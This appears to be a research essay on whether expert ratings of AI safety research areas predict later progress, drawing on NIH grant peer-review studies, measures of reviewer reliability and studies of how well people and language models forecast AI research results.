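Even a perfect measure of progress would not show what a grant achieved. Highly rated areas attract money, students and company teams, so they may advance whatever one funder does. Azoulay and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. If governments fund the most promising fields, funding will correlate with later patents even if the funding achieves nothing.

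A simple equation separates the effects:

progress = a + b × rating + c × extra money + d × (rating × extra money)

Ratings here are distances from the average rating. The coefficient b measures how much more highly rated areas advance without extra money, and c measures what extra money achieves in an area with an average rating. The benefit of following a ranking depends on d, which is positive only if money achieves more in highly rated areas. In the opening section's example, the highly rated topic was advancing faster even without the grant, but the grant added more in the low-rated one, so b is positive and d is negative.

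To estimate c and d, researchers need some areas to receive extra money for reasons unrelated to their prospects. One way to do this is a lottery in which reviewers reject the weak proposals, fund the few outstanding ones, and draw lots among those they cannot clearly rank. The winners and losers of the draw should be alike on average, so later differences reflect the grants or chance. The funder gives up little, because its reviewers had no strong preference within that group.

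A lottery needs many proposals, however. If grants raise a project's measured progress by half a standard deviation, about 126 proposals give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The quantity d is the difference between this effect in high-rated and low-rated areas, and detecting a d of half a standard deviation takes about 500 proposals. The British government's Alignment Project made 60 grants in its first round, so several funders would probably have to pool their lotteries over several years.

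Another design compares proposals just above a funding line with those just below it. If a funder scores every proposal and funds them in order until the money runs out, the last proposal funded and the first rejected are nearly equal in quality. This design costs the funder nothing extra, but it shows only what grants near the line achieve, and it requires the funder to follow its scores strictly. According to 80,000 Hours, most AI safety grantmakers rely on judgement and conversations instead.

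Researchers can also study an unexpected change in an area's budget, such as a donor's withdrawal for reasons unrelated to the research. They compare the area's progress before and after the change with that of similar areas whose budgets stayed the same. The main difficulty is finding a change unrelated to the area's prospects, since donors often leave when they lose confidence in the work.

Azoulay and colleagues combined the last two designs to study the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2012. The NIH's review committees each cover a scientific topic, while its institutes mostly cover diseases or parts of the body. During that period, a committee scored each application and converted the score to a percentile among its own applications. Each institute then had to fund the applications assigned to it in order of percentile until its budget ran out.

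The economists treated each combination of disease, scientific topic and year as a research area, and looked only at applications close to the funding line. If ten applications from one area fell in that range, chance alone would give it about five grants. If it received seven, the extra two were a windfall. They used these windfalls to estimate what extra money achieves. They controlled for lasting differences between areas and for changes over time in each disease and each topic. They report evidence that the remaining windfalls looked random.

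An additional $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two or three grants. This is a net figure, because the economists also counted related patents that did not build directly on NIH research, in case public money had replaced private work. The estimate has changed between versions. *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, gives 3.1, while the abstract of the working paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) gives 2.3. All three estimates are positive, but their size probably depends on choices in the analysis.

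Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the original grant targeted, so counting progress only within the funded disease would have missed about half of the benefit. AI safety research may spread in the same way, for example if a tool for interpreting models turns out to be most useful in tests for deception. If progress were counted only within each area, an area that mainly produces tools for others would look worse than it is.

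The main NIH result is an average across areas, so it estimates c but does not show whether funding achieved more in the areas that experts rated highest. AI safety also lacks most of what made the study possible, including decades of grants, a strict funding rule and an outcome that citations link to the research behind it.

### How much 76 areas can reveal

Without such a design, a funder can still ask the simpler question of whether higher-rated areas made more progress. The usual test calls a correlation significant if one at least that far from zero would appear less than 5 per cent of the time when no real relation exists. With the 76 scored areas of the IAPS ranking, that means an observed correlation of about 0.23 or more in either direction. Researchers usually also want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the relation is real. The smallest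 correlation that meets this standard is:

smallest detectable r = tanh( (1.96 + 0.84) / √(n − 3) )

Here n is the number of areas, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. The function tanh converts the result back to a correlation from a scale on which sampling error is about the same size for every correlation. For 76 areas the formula gives about 0.32, so a weaker correlation that would still be useful to a funder could easily go undetected in the survey.

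Small samples can also produce spurious correlations. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, two safety benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Comparing only the survey's top seven areas with their later progress could be just as misleading.

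Unreliable measures make a real relation harder to see. Reliability is how far a score would repeat with other qualified raters or other measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect repetition. If the errors in the ratings and the outcomes are independent, then:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcomes)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.25. With 76 areas, the chance of a significant result would be about 59 per cent.

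| True correlation | Reliability of ratings | Reliability of outcomes | Expected observed correlation | Areas needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 123 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 347 |

A reliability of 0.5 is plausible for the promise scores. Their standard deviation across the 76 areas is about 3.6 points. If the typical standard error were 2.5 points, error would account for 2.5² / 3.6², or about 48 per cent, of the variance, and reliability would be about 0.52. An area with four raters, average ratings of 4 and 3.5, and a variance of 1 on each statement would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues published variances only for the areas with the most and least agreement, so nobody outside the team can calculate the true average standard error.

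The areas also fall into 15 categories, and areas in one category often share raters and may advance together, so they are not independent. If half the variation in ratings and half the variation in progress lie between categories, the 76 areas provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. The smallest detectable correlation then rises to about 0.44.

Leaving out unfunded or low-ranked areas would weaken the observed correlation further. The top 20 promise scores are so close together that a correlation of 0.5 across all 76 areas would shrink to about 0.23 among them. A low correlation would also be hard to interpret. An observed correlation of 0.1 across 76 areas has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.13 to 0.32. If both reliabilities were 0.5, the top of that interval would correspond to a true correlation of more than 0.6.

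### A protocol for testing the ranking

Before anyone measures the results, the organisers of a useful test would publish the ratings to be tested, the outcomes to be measured, the dates and the planned analysis. The two years that the IAPS respondents had in mind are almost over, so some results are already public, and organisers could choose outcomes that favour areas they know have done well. A new survey would allow a cleaner test.

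Each area needs an outcome that suits its work, along with a protection against gaming. These are possible examples:

| Sub-area | Outcome | Protection against gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | Error in forecasts of new models' abilities | Researchers publish forecasts before the models' release |
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents | Share of planted harmful actions caught at a fixed false-alarm rate | Outsiders write the harmful actions |
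| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | Drop in successful attacks on one fixed model | Testers also count refusals of harmless requests |
| Formal verification of AI systems | Largest system with a proof of a stated safety property | An independent team checks the proof |

Organisers who use benchmarks should choose at least two with different scoring formats and report how each correlates with general capability. Since the units differ between areas, assessors would also need a common scale. One option is to set a goal for each area at the start and measure what share of the gap to that goal has been closed.

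The assessors should not have taken part in the survey, and they should not see the ratings or funding figures. For each area, they would read a file describing the state of the work at the start and at the end, and all the files would be the same length. The organisers cannot hide a published ranking completely, but they can ask assessors afterwards whether they remembered it and repeat the analysis without those who did.

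Several assessors should judge each area, because one opinion is a poor measure. If a single assessor's scores have a reliability of 0.25, the average of three has a reliability of 0.5 and the average of nine has 0.75. Nine assessors for each of 76 areas would mean 684 assessments, or about 340 hours of work at half an hour each. Paying for that time would cost little compared with a $10 million grant.

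The organisers would also record how much money each area received before and during the test, including estimates of what companies spent on their own research. They would need to decide in advance how to divide grants that cover several areas. If an area received no additional money, its progress is little evidence of whether $10 million would have helped. The organisers should also record which grants the ranking influenced and which grants funders allocated by lottery, since the lottery grants provide the best evidence on d.

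The first test should compare progress with the tractability ratings, not the promise scores. A promise score also includes importance, and an area can advance quickly on a problem that matters little. To test the full promise score, a separate panel would have to judge how much the measured progress lowers the risk of severe harm.

The organisers should then compare the ratings with simple rules that need no survey. One rule gives every area an equal share. Another gives more to areas where the number of papers grew fastest in the two years before the ratings. The organisers would divide the same imaginary budget according to the ratings and each rule, then calculate the average progress of the funded areas, weighted by the money each received. Where lotteries or windfalls make it possible to estimate the effect of the grants, they would use that estimate instead of total progress.

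Past growth in a research area could explain much of the ratings' apparent success at predicting progress. For example, if ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with later progress and 0.6 with past growth, and past growth has a correlation of 0.5 with later progress, then adjusting for past growth lowers the ratings' correlation with progress to about 0.14. In that case, the experts would mostly have picked areas that were already expanding, which a funder could have found by counting papers.

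## What grant reviewers' scores predict

Outside AI safety, economists and medical researchers have compared experts' scores with later results for more than 100,000 research grants. Most of their evidence comes from the NIH, whose panels score proposals before the work begins.

### From a panel's score to a funding decision

NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how a panel scores grant applications. At least three members read each application, write critiques and give it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. The panel usually discusses only the better-scoring half. After each discussion, every member gives a score, including those who did not write a critique, and the NIH averages these scores and multiplies the result by 10. In an example from NIAID, the NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases, an average of 1.34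 becomes a final score of 13.

The NIH converts many of these scores into percentiles. NINDS's *Scoring and Summary Statements* explains that a percentile ranks an application against the others that the same panel reviewed at its last three meetings. A lower percentile is better, so an application at the 5th percentile scored better than about 95 per cent of those applications.

The NIH's institutes then choose which applications to fund. About half of them used to set a payline, a cut-off score or percentile within which they normally funded every application, according to NIH (2025). They also funded some applications outside the payline and rejected some within it. The NIH stopped using paylines in January 2026, but the studies of its grants described here all cover earlier years, when scores largely decided who received money.

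### Better scores go with more output on average

Danielle Li, who also studied reviewers close to an applicant's field, ran the largest test of what reviewers' scores predict with Leila Agha. Their 2015 paper, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, covers 137,215 project grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, Li and Agha counted the publications from the first five years, the citations to those publications up to 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its publications.

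The study compared grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier publications and grants, career stage, degrees, institution and gender. One standard deviation in reviewers' scores was about 10 percentile points in this sample.

| Outcome | Change when the score is one standard deviation worse |
|---|---|
| Publications | −7% |
| Citations | −15% |
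| Papers among the most cited 5% of their year | −16% |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | −19% |
| Papers among the most cited 0.1% | −22% |
| Patents that build on the research | −14% |

The adjustments matter because a panel could seem to predict success by favouring famous applicants. Before Li and Agha adjusted for applicants' backgrounds, a score one standard deviation worse went with 19.6 per cent fewer citations. Adjusting for past publications reduced this to 15.2 per cent, and all the other adjustments reduced it only to 14.8 per cent. The panels therefore learned something from the proposals that a funder could not have learned by counting the applicants' earlier papers.

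In Li and Agha's study, scores were most informative about the very best proposals. A grant near the top of the ranking was expected to produce 0.05 more papers in the most cited 0.1 per cent than a grant near the 10th percentile, which is about double the average number. The difference between the 20th and 30th percentiles was only 0.0004. In *What does peer review know?*, the economist Matt Clancy finds even the doubling modest. He argues that if reviewers were really accurate, one might expect the top proposals to produce ten times as many such papers as an average one. The panels were also no better than applicants' track records at screening out projects whose papers few people would cite.

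### Why the same scores barely predict a single grant

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because applications with worse scores rarely win funding today. Within this group, the correlation between scores and output was about 0.09 (r squared = 0.0078). In a second statistical analysis, the scores also explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in output.

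In a pair with one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better percentile about 54 per cent of the time. Even among the 1,987 grants with a perfect score (percentile zero), 17 per cent produced no citations.

The two papers' results nearly agree, although they seem to contradict each other. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample received 291 citations, so a 15 per cent drop is about 43. Dividing that by the standard deviation across grants, 574, gives a correlation of about 0.075 and an r squared of about 0.006. The conversion is rough because the 15 per cent comes from a model with many adjustments. It still shows that Li and Agha were describing how citations change with score on average, while Fang and colleagues were describing how widely individual grants vary around that trend.

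A slope of this size matters to a funder with thousands of grants, but a funder with a few dozen would hardly notice it. Suppose two groups of 100 grants differ by one standard deviation in their scores. The better-scored group should average 43 more citations per grant, but chance typically moves the difference between the two averages by about 81, so the worse-scored group would average more citations about 30 per cent of the time. With 1,000 grants in each group, this would happen about 5 per cent of the time.

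The disagreement is partly about method. Fang and colleagues analysed raw citation counts, which a few very highly cited grants can dominate. Clancy prefers a logarithmic scale for such uneven data and therefore sides with Li and Agha, although he thinks both analyses show that scores are not very informative. Fang and colleagues also suspect that timing explains part of the relation between scores and citations. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while paylines became stricter, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha compared grants from the same year, which should largely remove this effect.

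Smaller studies have often found no link between scores and outcomes. Fang and colleagues cite two, one of more than 400 grant renewals in general medical science and one of 1,492 heart, lung and blood grants. In *Association of percentile ranking with citation impact and productivity*, Doyle, Quinn and colleagues (2015) examined 1,755 new mental health grants and found no association between percentile and either citations or productivity. A study of that size would usually detect a correlation of 0.09, so either scores predict less in mental health research or the figure for the whole NIH is slightly too high.

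In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) report a far stronger relationship between scores and citations, with an r squared of 0.44, but it applies to group averages rather than individual projects. They studied an unnamed biomedical programme that received 2,063 applications over eight years and funded 227. They grouped projects with identical scores and averaged the citations within each of the 21 groups, which cancels much of the scatter between individual projects. They also compared the better-scored projects with the worse-scored ones, and the result implies that scores accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in citations among individual projects.

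Before these calculations, Gallo and colleagues removed one project with an excellent score and an exceptional number of citations. The science blog Nintil objects that such cases are what matter in impactful science. The objection has some force, because 30 per cent of the programme's funded projects produced 89 per cent of the citations. Leaving out the biggest success could hide the reviewers' most valuable decision, though one project's success could equally be luck.

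### Results exist only for funded proposals

All these studies compare only grants that had already passed review. Leaving out low-scoring cases weakens the correlation between scores and outcomes, an effect called range restriction. For example, a university that admits only the top tenth of candidates may find that entrance marks barely predict its students' grades, even if most of the candidates it rejected would have failed.

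If the relation is a straight line and the scatter around it is the same everywhere, a standard formula estimates the correlation among all applications:

r_all = (r_funded / u) / √(1 − r_funded² + r_funded² / u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of scores among the observed grants divided by the standard deviation among all applications. Percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. The standard deviation in Fang and colleagues' sample was about 5.6, so u is about 0.19. A correlation of 0.09 among those grants would then correspond to about 0.4 among all applications, which would be useful for prediction.

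The true figure is probably lower, because citations cannot keep falling at a constant rate. Fang and colleagues found that citations fall by about 9.6 for each percentile point. At that rate, a typical grant would reach zero citations at around the 40th percentile and could fall no further. Li and Agha's results also suggest that the decline levels off well before that point. We cannot tell from data on funded grants how the unfunded applications would have turned out.

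A few studies partly avoid the problem. NIH staff sometimes funded applications that had scored badly, and about 1 per cent of the grants Li and Agha studied had scores worse than the 50th percentile. Among these grants, worse scores were associated with more citations. The staff presumably saw something in them that the panel had missed or undervalued, so these grants are a poor guide to the average rejected application. They are some evidence for occasionally letting an experienced grantmaker overrule a ranking, although the group is small.

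The 2009 economic stimulus provided a better test, because it gave the NIH $1.7 billion for projects it would not normally have funded. Clancy reports that a 2015 study by Park, Lee and Kim found that regular projects produced 13 per cent more publications than stimulus projects. A regular project had a 7 per cent chance of producing a paper in the study's top 5 per cent by citations, compared with 4 per cent for a stimulus project. Regular projects also produced 17.9 per cent more publications per dollar, according to a passage Nintil quotes from the study.

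This comparison is also limited because Park and colleagues lacked the data to compare proposals just above the usual funding line with those just below it. The regular group therefore includes the best proposals, where scores are most informative. Nintil also thinks the stimulus projects were probably near misses rather than typical rejections. Still, the study comes closer to measuring marginal return than a correlation does. When the NIH went further down its list, each extra grant produced almost 90 per cent as many papers as a regular one, but not much more than half as many of the most cited papers.

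Academic journals offer another way around range restriction, because authors usually publish rejected papers elsewhere. Clancy describes a study by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna of about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Among the papers they rejected, those with better reviews later received more citations. In a smaller study of three medical journals, however, editors had rejected the 14 papers that were later cited most in the sample. Reviewing a finished paper is also easier than reviewing a plan, because reviewers can see the results.

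### How far reviewers agree

A score cannot predict much if it depends mainly on who read the proposal. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

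This result also covers only a narrow range of quality, because the NIH had eventually funded all the applications, some at the first attempt and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The experiment therefore showed that reviewers could not tell good proposals from excellent ones, but it did not test whether they could recognise bad ones.

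In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree more but did not make scores more repeatable across panels. Carnes and Pier measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion, and afterwards it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. A workshop or Delphi study that ends in consensus might likewise have reached a different consensus with other participants.

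Reviewers agree more when the proposals vary more in quality. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites seven earlier studies in which the reliability of several reviewers' combined scores ranged from 0 to 0.5. Some of those studies covered only the best applications, such as the top 18 per cent. When researchers analysed the full range of applications from two other sources, reliability was at least 0.6. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones.

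The largest recent study covers 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, put the reliability of a single review at 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews a typical application received raised this to 0.50 to 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

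These figures come from the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of k reviews when a single review has reliability ρ:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

At Norway's Research Council, by far the largest of the four funders, ρ was 0.23. At that value, the combined reliability would be 0.47 for three reviewers and 0.54 for four. Many areas in the IAPS survey had three or four raters, and the previous section's rough estimate of the reliability of its promise scores was similar, at about 0.5.

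Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed about 15 per cent more than general panel members, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that specialists notice more of the issues on which informed people differ. They also calculated that removing every reviewer's habitual strictness or generosity would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement came from how individual reviewers judged particular applications. Correcting for strictness might help the IAPS survey more, since different people rated different fields there, but it would not reduce this larger source of disagreement.

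*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that independent reviewers' scores for a European fellowship scheme were generally close to one another and to the score they later settled on together. The researchers think the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. If nearly every proposal is good, reviewers can give similar scores without being able to tell which is best. One of the Norwegian funders had the smallest disagreements of the four and also the lowest reliability, because its scores hardly varied.

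Disagreement among reviewers only partly explains why scores predict so little. If the panels' scores had a reliability of 0.5, perfectly reliable scores would raise a correlation of 0.09 only to about 0.13. Reliability is probably lower than 0.5 among the top fifth of applications, so the improvement could be larger. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the research itself. Gallo and colleagues point out that a project's success also depends on scientific, administrative and personal events that no plan can include.

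### Replacing exact scores

Fang and colleagues conclude that reviewers could identify the best 20 per cent of applications, and the funder could then choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already adopted a lottery for one of its grant schemes by 2015. If scores explain only 1 per cent of the variation, choosing by lottery might seem no worse than choosing by score.

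The same data suggest that choosing by lottery would noticeably reduce citations. Suppose a funder can afford half of the applications in the top 20 per cent. The average percentile of the funded applications will be about 5 if the funder takes the better-scored half and about 10 if it draws lots. By the slope that Fang and colleagues report, that difference means about 48 fewer citations per grant, or roughly 16 per cent of the average. Li and Agha's estimate implies a loss of about 8 per cent. A lottery would save reviewers the time they now spend on fine distinctions, and the funder could use it to test what its grants achieve. Whether these benefits justify the loss depends on the cost of reviewing, which Li and Agha did not include.

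The NIH is also moving away from exact scores, though without a lottery. In August 2026 it proposed to tell applicants and its own staff only whether an application was in the top quarter, the second quarter or the bottom half. One reason it gives is that scores are estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability". Staff would choose among applications using the written critiques and the institute's priorities.

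The share of NIH grant applications funded fell from about 20 per cent to about 13 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a biomedical researcher. If that rate continued and every grant went to the top-scoring quarter of applications, staff would reject nearly half of that group without knowing the exact scores.

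The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which conducted the study by Gallo and colleagues, opposes the change (AIBS, 2026). In *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, Marcum (2026) warns that staff may build their own undocumented rankings from the critiques. He wants the NIH to publish full scores for both funded and unfunded applications.

The proposal could make it easier to test what scores predict. The NIH would still calculate an exact score for each discussed application to assign its category. If it kept those scores and later gave them to researchers, the researchers could study grants chosen by people who had not seen the scores. The funded grants would probably cover a wider range of scores than under a strict payline, so range restriction would be less severe.

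### From single proposals to whole fields

NIH reviewers read a detailed plan by named scientists, while the IAPS respondents saw only brief topic descriptions. Li and Agha found that panels add information beyond the applicant's record, and much of that information probably comes from details that a topic description lacks. If scores based on a full proposal predict so little about a single grant's outcome, a topic rating is unlikely to predict much about a grant's outcome either.

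Predicting the progress of a whole area may be easier. An area contains many projects, so some of their good and bad luck cancels out, as it does in a large group of grants. Other sources also fund research in low-ranked areas, so someone testing the survey could observe progress across the whole ranking. But less of the luck cancels out in an area with few projects, or in one where a single breakthrough accounts for most of the progress.

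The NIH studies provide almost no evidence about whether experts can compare fields. A percentile ranks an application only against others that the same panel reviewed, and Li and Agha compared grants within the same panel and year. Their results therefore suggest that specialists can pick slightly better projects within their own topic, but don't show whether experts can judge if immunology deserves more money than cancer biology. A funder makes that kind of judgement when it uses the IAPS ranking to choose between evaluations and theory.

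Citations also don't directly measure what either kind of funder wants, whether better health or less harm from AI. Li and Agha wanted to link grants to health and survival but found such measures too difficult to construct. Reviewers who predict citations may partly be predicting what their colleagues will find interesting.

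## How well researchers predict results in AI research

Medical funders may wait a decade to learn whether a grant produced useful results. In many parts of AI research, a new method gets a benchmark score within weeks, so specialists can predict which of two methods will do better and soon find out whether they were right. Studies have also compared reviewers' opinions of AI ideas and papers with how those ideas and papers later fared.

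### Picking the better of two methods

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 specialists could tell which of two competing research ideas had worked better. The ideas came from published papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Each question stated a goal, such as getting a chatbot to give harmful answers, and described two methods without their results. The right answer was the method that did better on most of the benchmarks.

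Five specialists judged the pairs in each of five topics, one of which was alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Each topic had 6 to 12 pairs, for a total of 45. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each answer, and about two-thirds of them had published on their topic.

| Who predicted | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five specialists | 45 | 48.9% |
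| Best specialist in each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained language model | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained language model | 1,585 | 77.0% |

Wen and colleagues trained the language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 other pairs and connected it to a tool that finds and summarises earlier papers.

The specialists' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs. With so few pairs, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 35 to 63 per cent, so they may have been slightly worse than chance or noticeably better. The model got 29 right, with an interval of about 50 to 77 per cent. If two equally good predictors made their mistakes independently, one would beat the other by at least seven pairs roughly 15 per cent of the time, so the test is weak evidence that the model is better than specialists. It is stronger evidence that the specialists were not very accurate on these pairs, since a group with a true accuracy of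 70 per cent would almost never score as low as 22.

The 60 per cent for the best specialists is not evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues picked the best person in each topic by their score on the same pairs that produced that figure. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs each, the best would get about 69 per cent right on average.

Individual answers matched the majority vote 75 per cent of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between conference reviewers. But five people answering by coin toss would match the majority 69 per cent of the time, because each person's answer counts towards that majority. The specialists seem to have had little shared sense of which ideas would work, so combining their answers could not add much.

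These pairs may also have been harder than usual. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset, and their model did much better on the full test. They also report that mathematically complex ideas often misled the specialists, but they showed this on pairs where the more complex idea had lost, so it is unclear whether a preference for complexity hurts predictions in general.

The two ideas in each pair came from the same paper, because different papers use different data and settings. The two methods therefore had the same goal, and the same team had usually tested them under the same conditions. A funder choosing between AI evaluations and formal verification has a harder task, because the two fields have no common benchmark and the funder also has to guess who will do the work and what they will try.

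Comparing fields may be easier in another way. Researchers usually compare a new method with strong earlier ones, so the two ideas in a pair are often close rivals, while two fields may differ much more. People who cannot tell which of two close rivals is better may still recognise a field that has stalled. The result therefore gives more reason to doubt a high tractability rating when the rating depends on one particular method working.

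### Language models as forecasters

Before training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent on the full test. Wen and colleagues asked it about each pair of ideas twice, swapping their order, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25 per cent under this rule, so the models faced a stricter test than the specialists, who answered once.

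A model could still get clues from published papers, for instance by detecting which idea is newer. Wen and colleagues found little sign of this when they split the pairs by which idea was newer. They also tested the model on 33 unpublished pairs, and it was right 63.6 per cent of the time. Coin tosses would do at least as well in about 8 per cent of such tests. Each of these pairs compared a new idea with an existing method, so a fixed rule such as "the new idea loses" might have done as well.

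Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs of methods from 724 public NLP leaderboards. A small model trained on most of these pairs was right on 77.1 per cent of the 869 held back for testing, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5, which had no such training. The trained model was right 71 per cent of the time when the two scores were about one standard deviation apart, and about 85 per cent when they were two or three apart. That supports the idea that large differences are easier to predict, but GPT-5 did no better on the wider gaps, so the pattern may depend on the training.

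The test ideas in the main test came from the same years as the training ideas, so it was not a true forecast. Mule and colleagues also tried 705 pairs from other parts of AI, such as speech synthesis, with results published from 2024 onwards. The trained model's accuracy fell to 46 per cent, the same as GPT-5's, and the best of its variants reached 49 per cent. These scores are above the 25 per cent expected from guessing afresh each time, but they show that what a model learns in one field may help much less in another. A funder comparing fields would need a model whose learning carries over between them.

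People did better on a broader test. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CUSP, a set of questions about 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight disciplines. Some questions were about whether a stated result would appear by a certain date, and others were about which of four approaches would produce it.

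None of the six models tested got more than 52.6 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right on events after their training data ended. Always answering "no" would have scored 57 per cent. The models were much better at picking the approach, with GPT-5.4 right 79 per cent of the time. This suggests that a forecaster can know how a problem might be solved without knowing whether anyone will solve it soon, and tractability ratings require the latter.

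Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background evidence on 100 events in AI research. People answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5 per cent for GPT-4o. This does not show that people forecast better than current models, because GPT-4o is a 2024 model and was far behind GPT-5.4 at picking the approach.

The 73 per cent and the specialists' near-chance result in NLP come from different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. Many of the "no" questions in CUSP described altered versions of real findings, and a careful reader may notice that an altered claim is less plausible. The participants also answered after many of the events had happened. They skipped any they recognised, but a half-remembered headline could still have helped. CUSP's events come from prominent journals, popular AI papers and benchmark records, so the questions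 are a poor test of whether people can foresee which projects will fail. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to the progress of entire fields.

All six models also predicted advances later than they came, with median errors from four months to more than two years. Human forecasters may also have been too cautious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both AI experts and forecasters with strong track records raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026, though this change does not show which of their forecasts were more accurate.

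If respondents to the IAPS survey, who answered by March 2025, underestimated the pace of AI progress, their tractability ratings could be too low in some areas and too high in others. Better AI agents could speed up research that consists mostly of running experiments, but they could also be harder to supervise. Such uneven errors could change how the areas rank, whereas an error shared equally by all areas would hardly change the ranking.

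### Ratings before and after the work

Funders usually have to choose between proposals that reviewers have rated, rather than between finished methods. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested how well such ratings hold up once someone does the work. Forty-three researchers each carried out one NLP idea that reviewers had rated in an earlier study. NLP researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and a language model had written 24.

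The researchers chose their topics, but Si and colleagues randomly assigned the ideas within each topic. This gave low-rated ideas a chance to succeed, which they rarely get in studies of grants. Each researcher spent about 103 hours on average working on an idea and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers then judged the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

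| Ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, before the work | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human, after the work | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI, before the work | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI, after the work | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The overall score fell by 0.63 points for the human ideas and by 1.98 for the AI ideas. Reviewers preferred the AI ideas on all four measures before the work and the human ideas on all four afterwards, although the final differences could be due to chance.

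The early ratings also barely predicted which individual ideas would do well. Overall scores before and after the work had a correlation of 0.16 among the human ideas and −0.09 among the AI ideas. Combining the two groups gives about 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.30 to 0.33. The ratings may have had no predictive value, or their correlation with later scores may have been about 0.3, which the opening section described as useful to a funder. Different reviewers judged the ideas before and after the work, and their disagreements would have made any real relation look weaker.

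The fall happened partly because reviewers often assumed, before the work was done, that the method would succeed. One of them wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments worked, but that this was "pretty hard to predict". Once they had results, reviewers noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The importance statement in the IAPS survey contains the same assumption, so a topic can keep a high importance rating no matter how often its methods fail.

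Changes to the plans explain little of the fall. The researchers mostly adjusted details such as datasets and models. In six projects based on AI ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but the results were similar without those six. The findings may not apply to larger safety projects, because all the ideas were about prompting language models, each could be carried out within three months, and only six of the projects were about safety.

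This study and the one by Wen and colleagues are not fully independent. Chenglei Si worked on both, and the unpublished pairs in the first study came from the same project as the ideas in the second.

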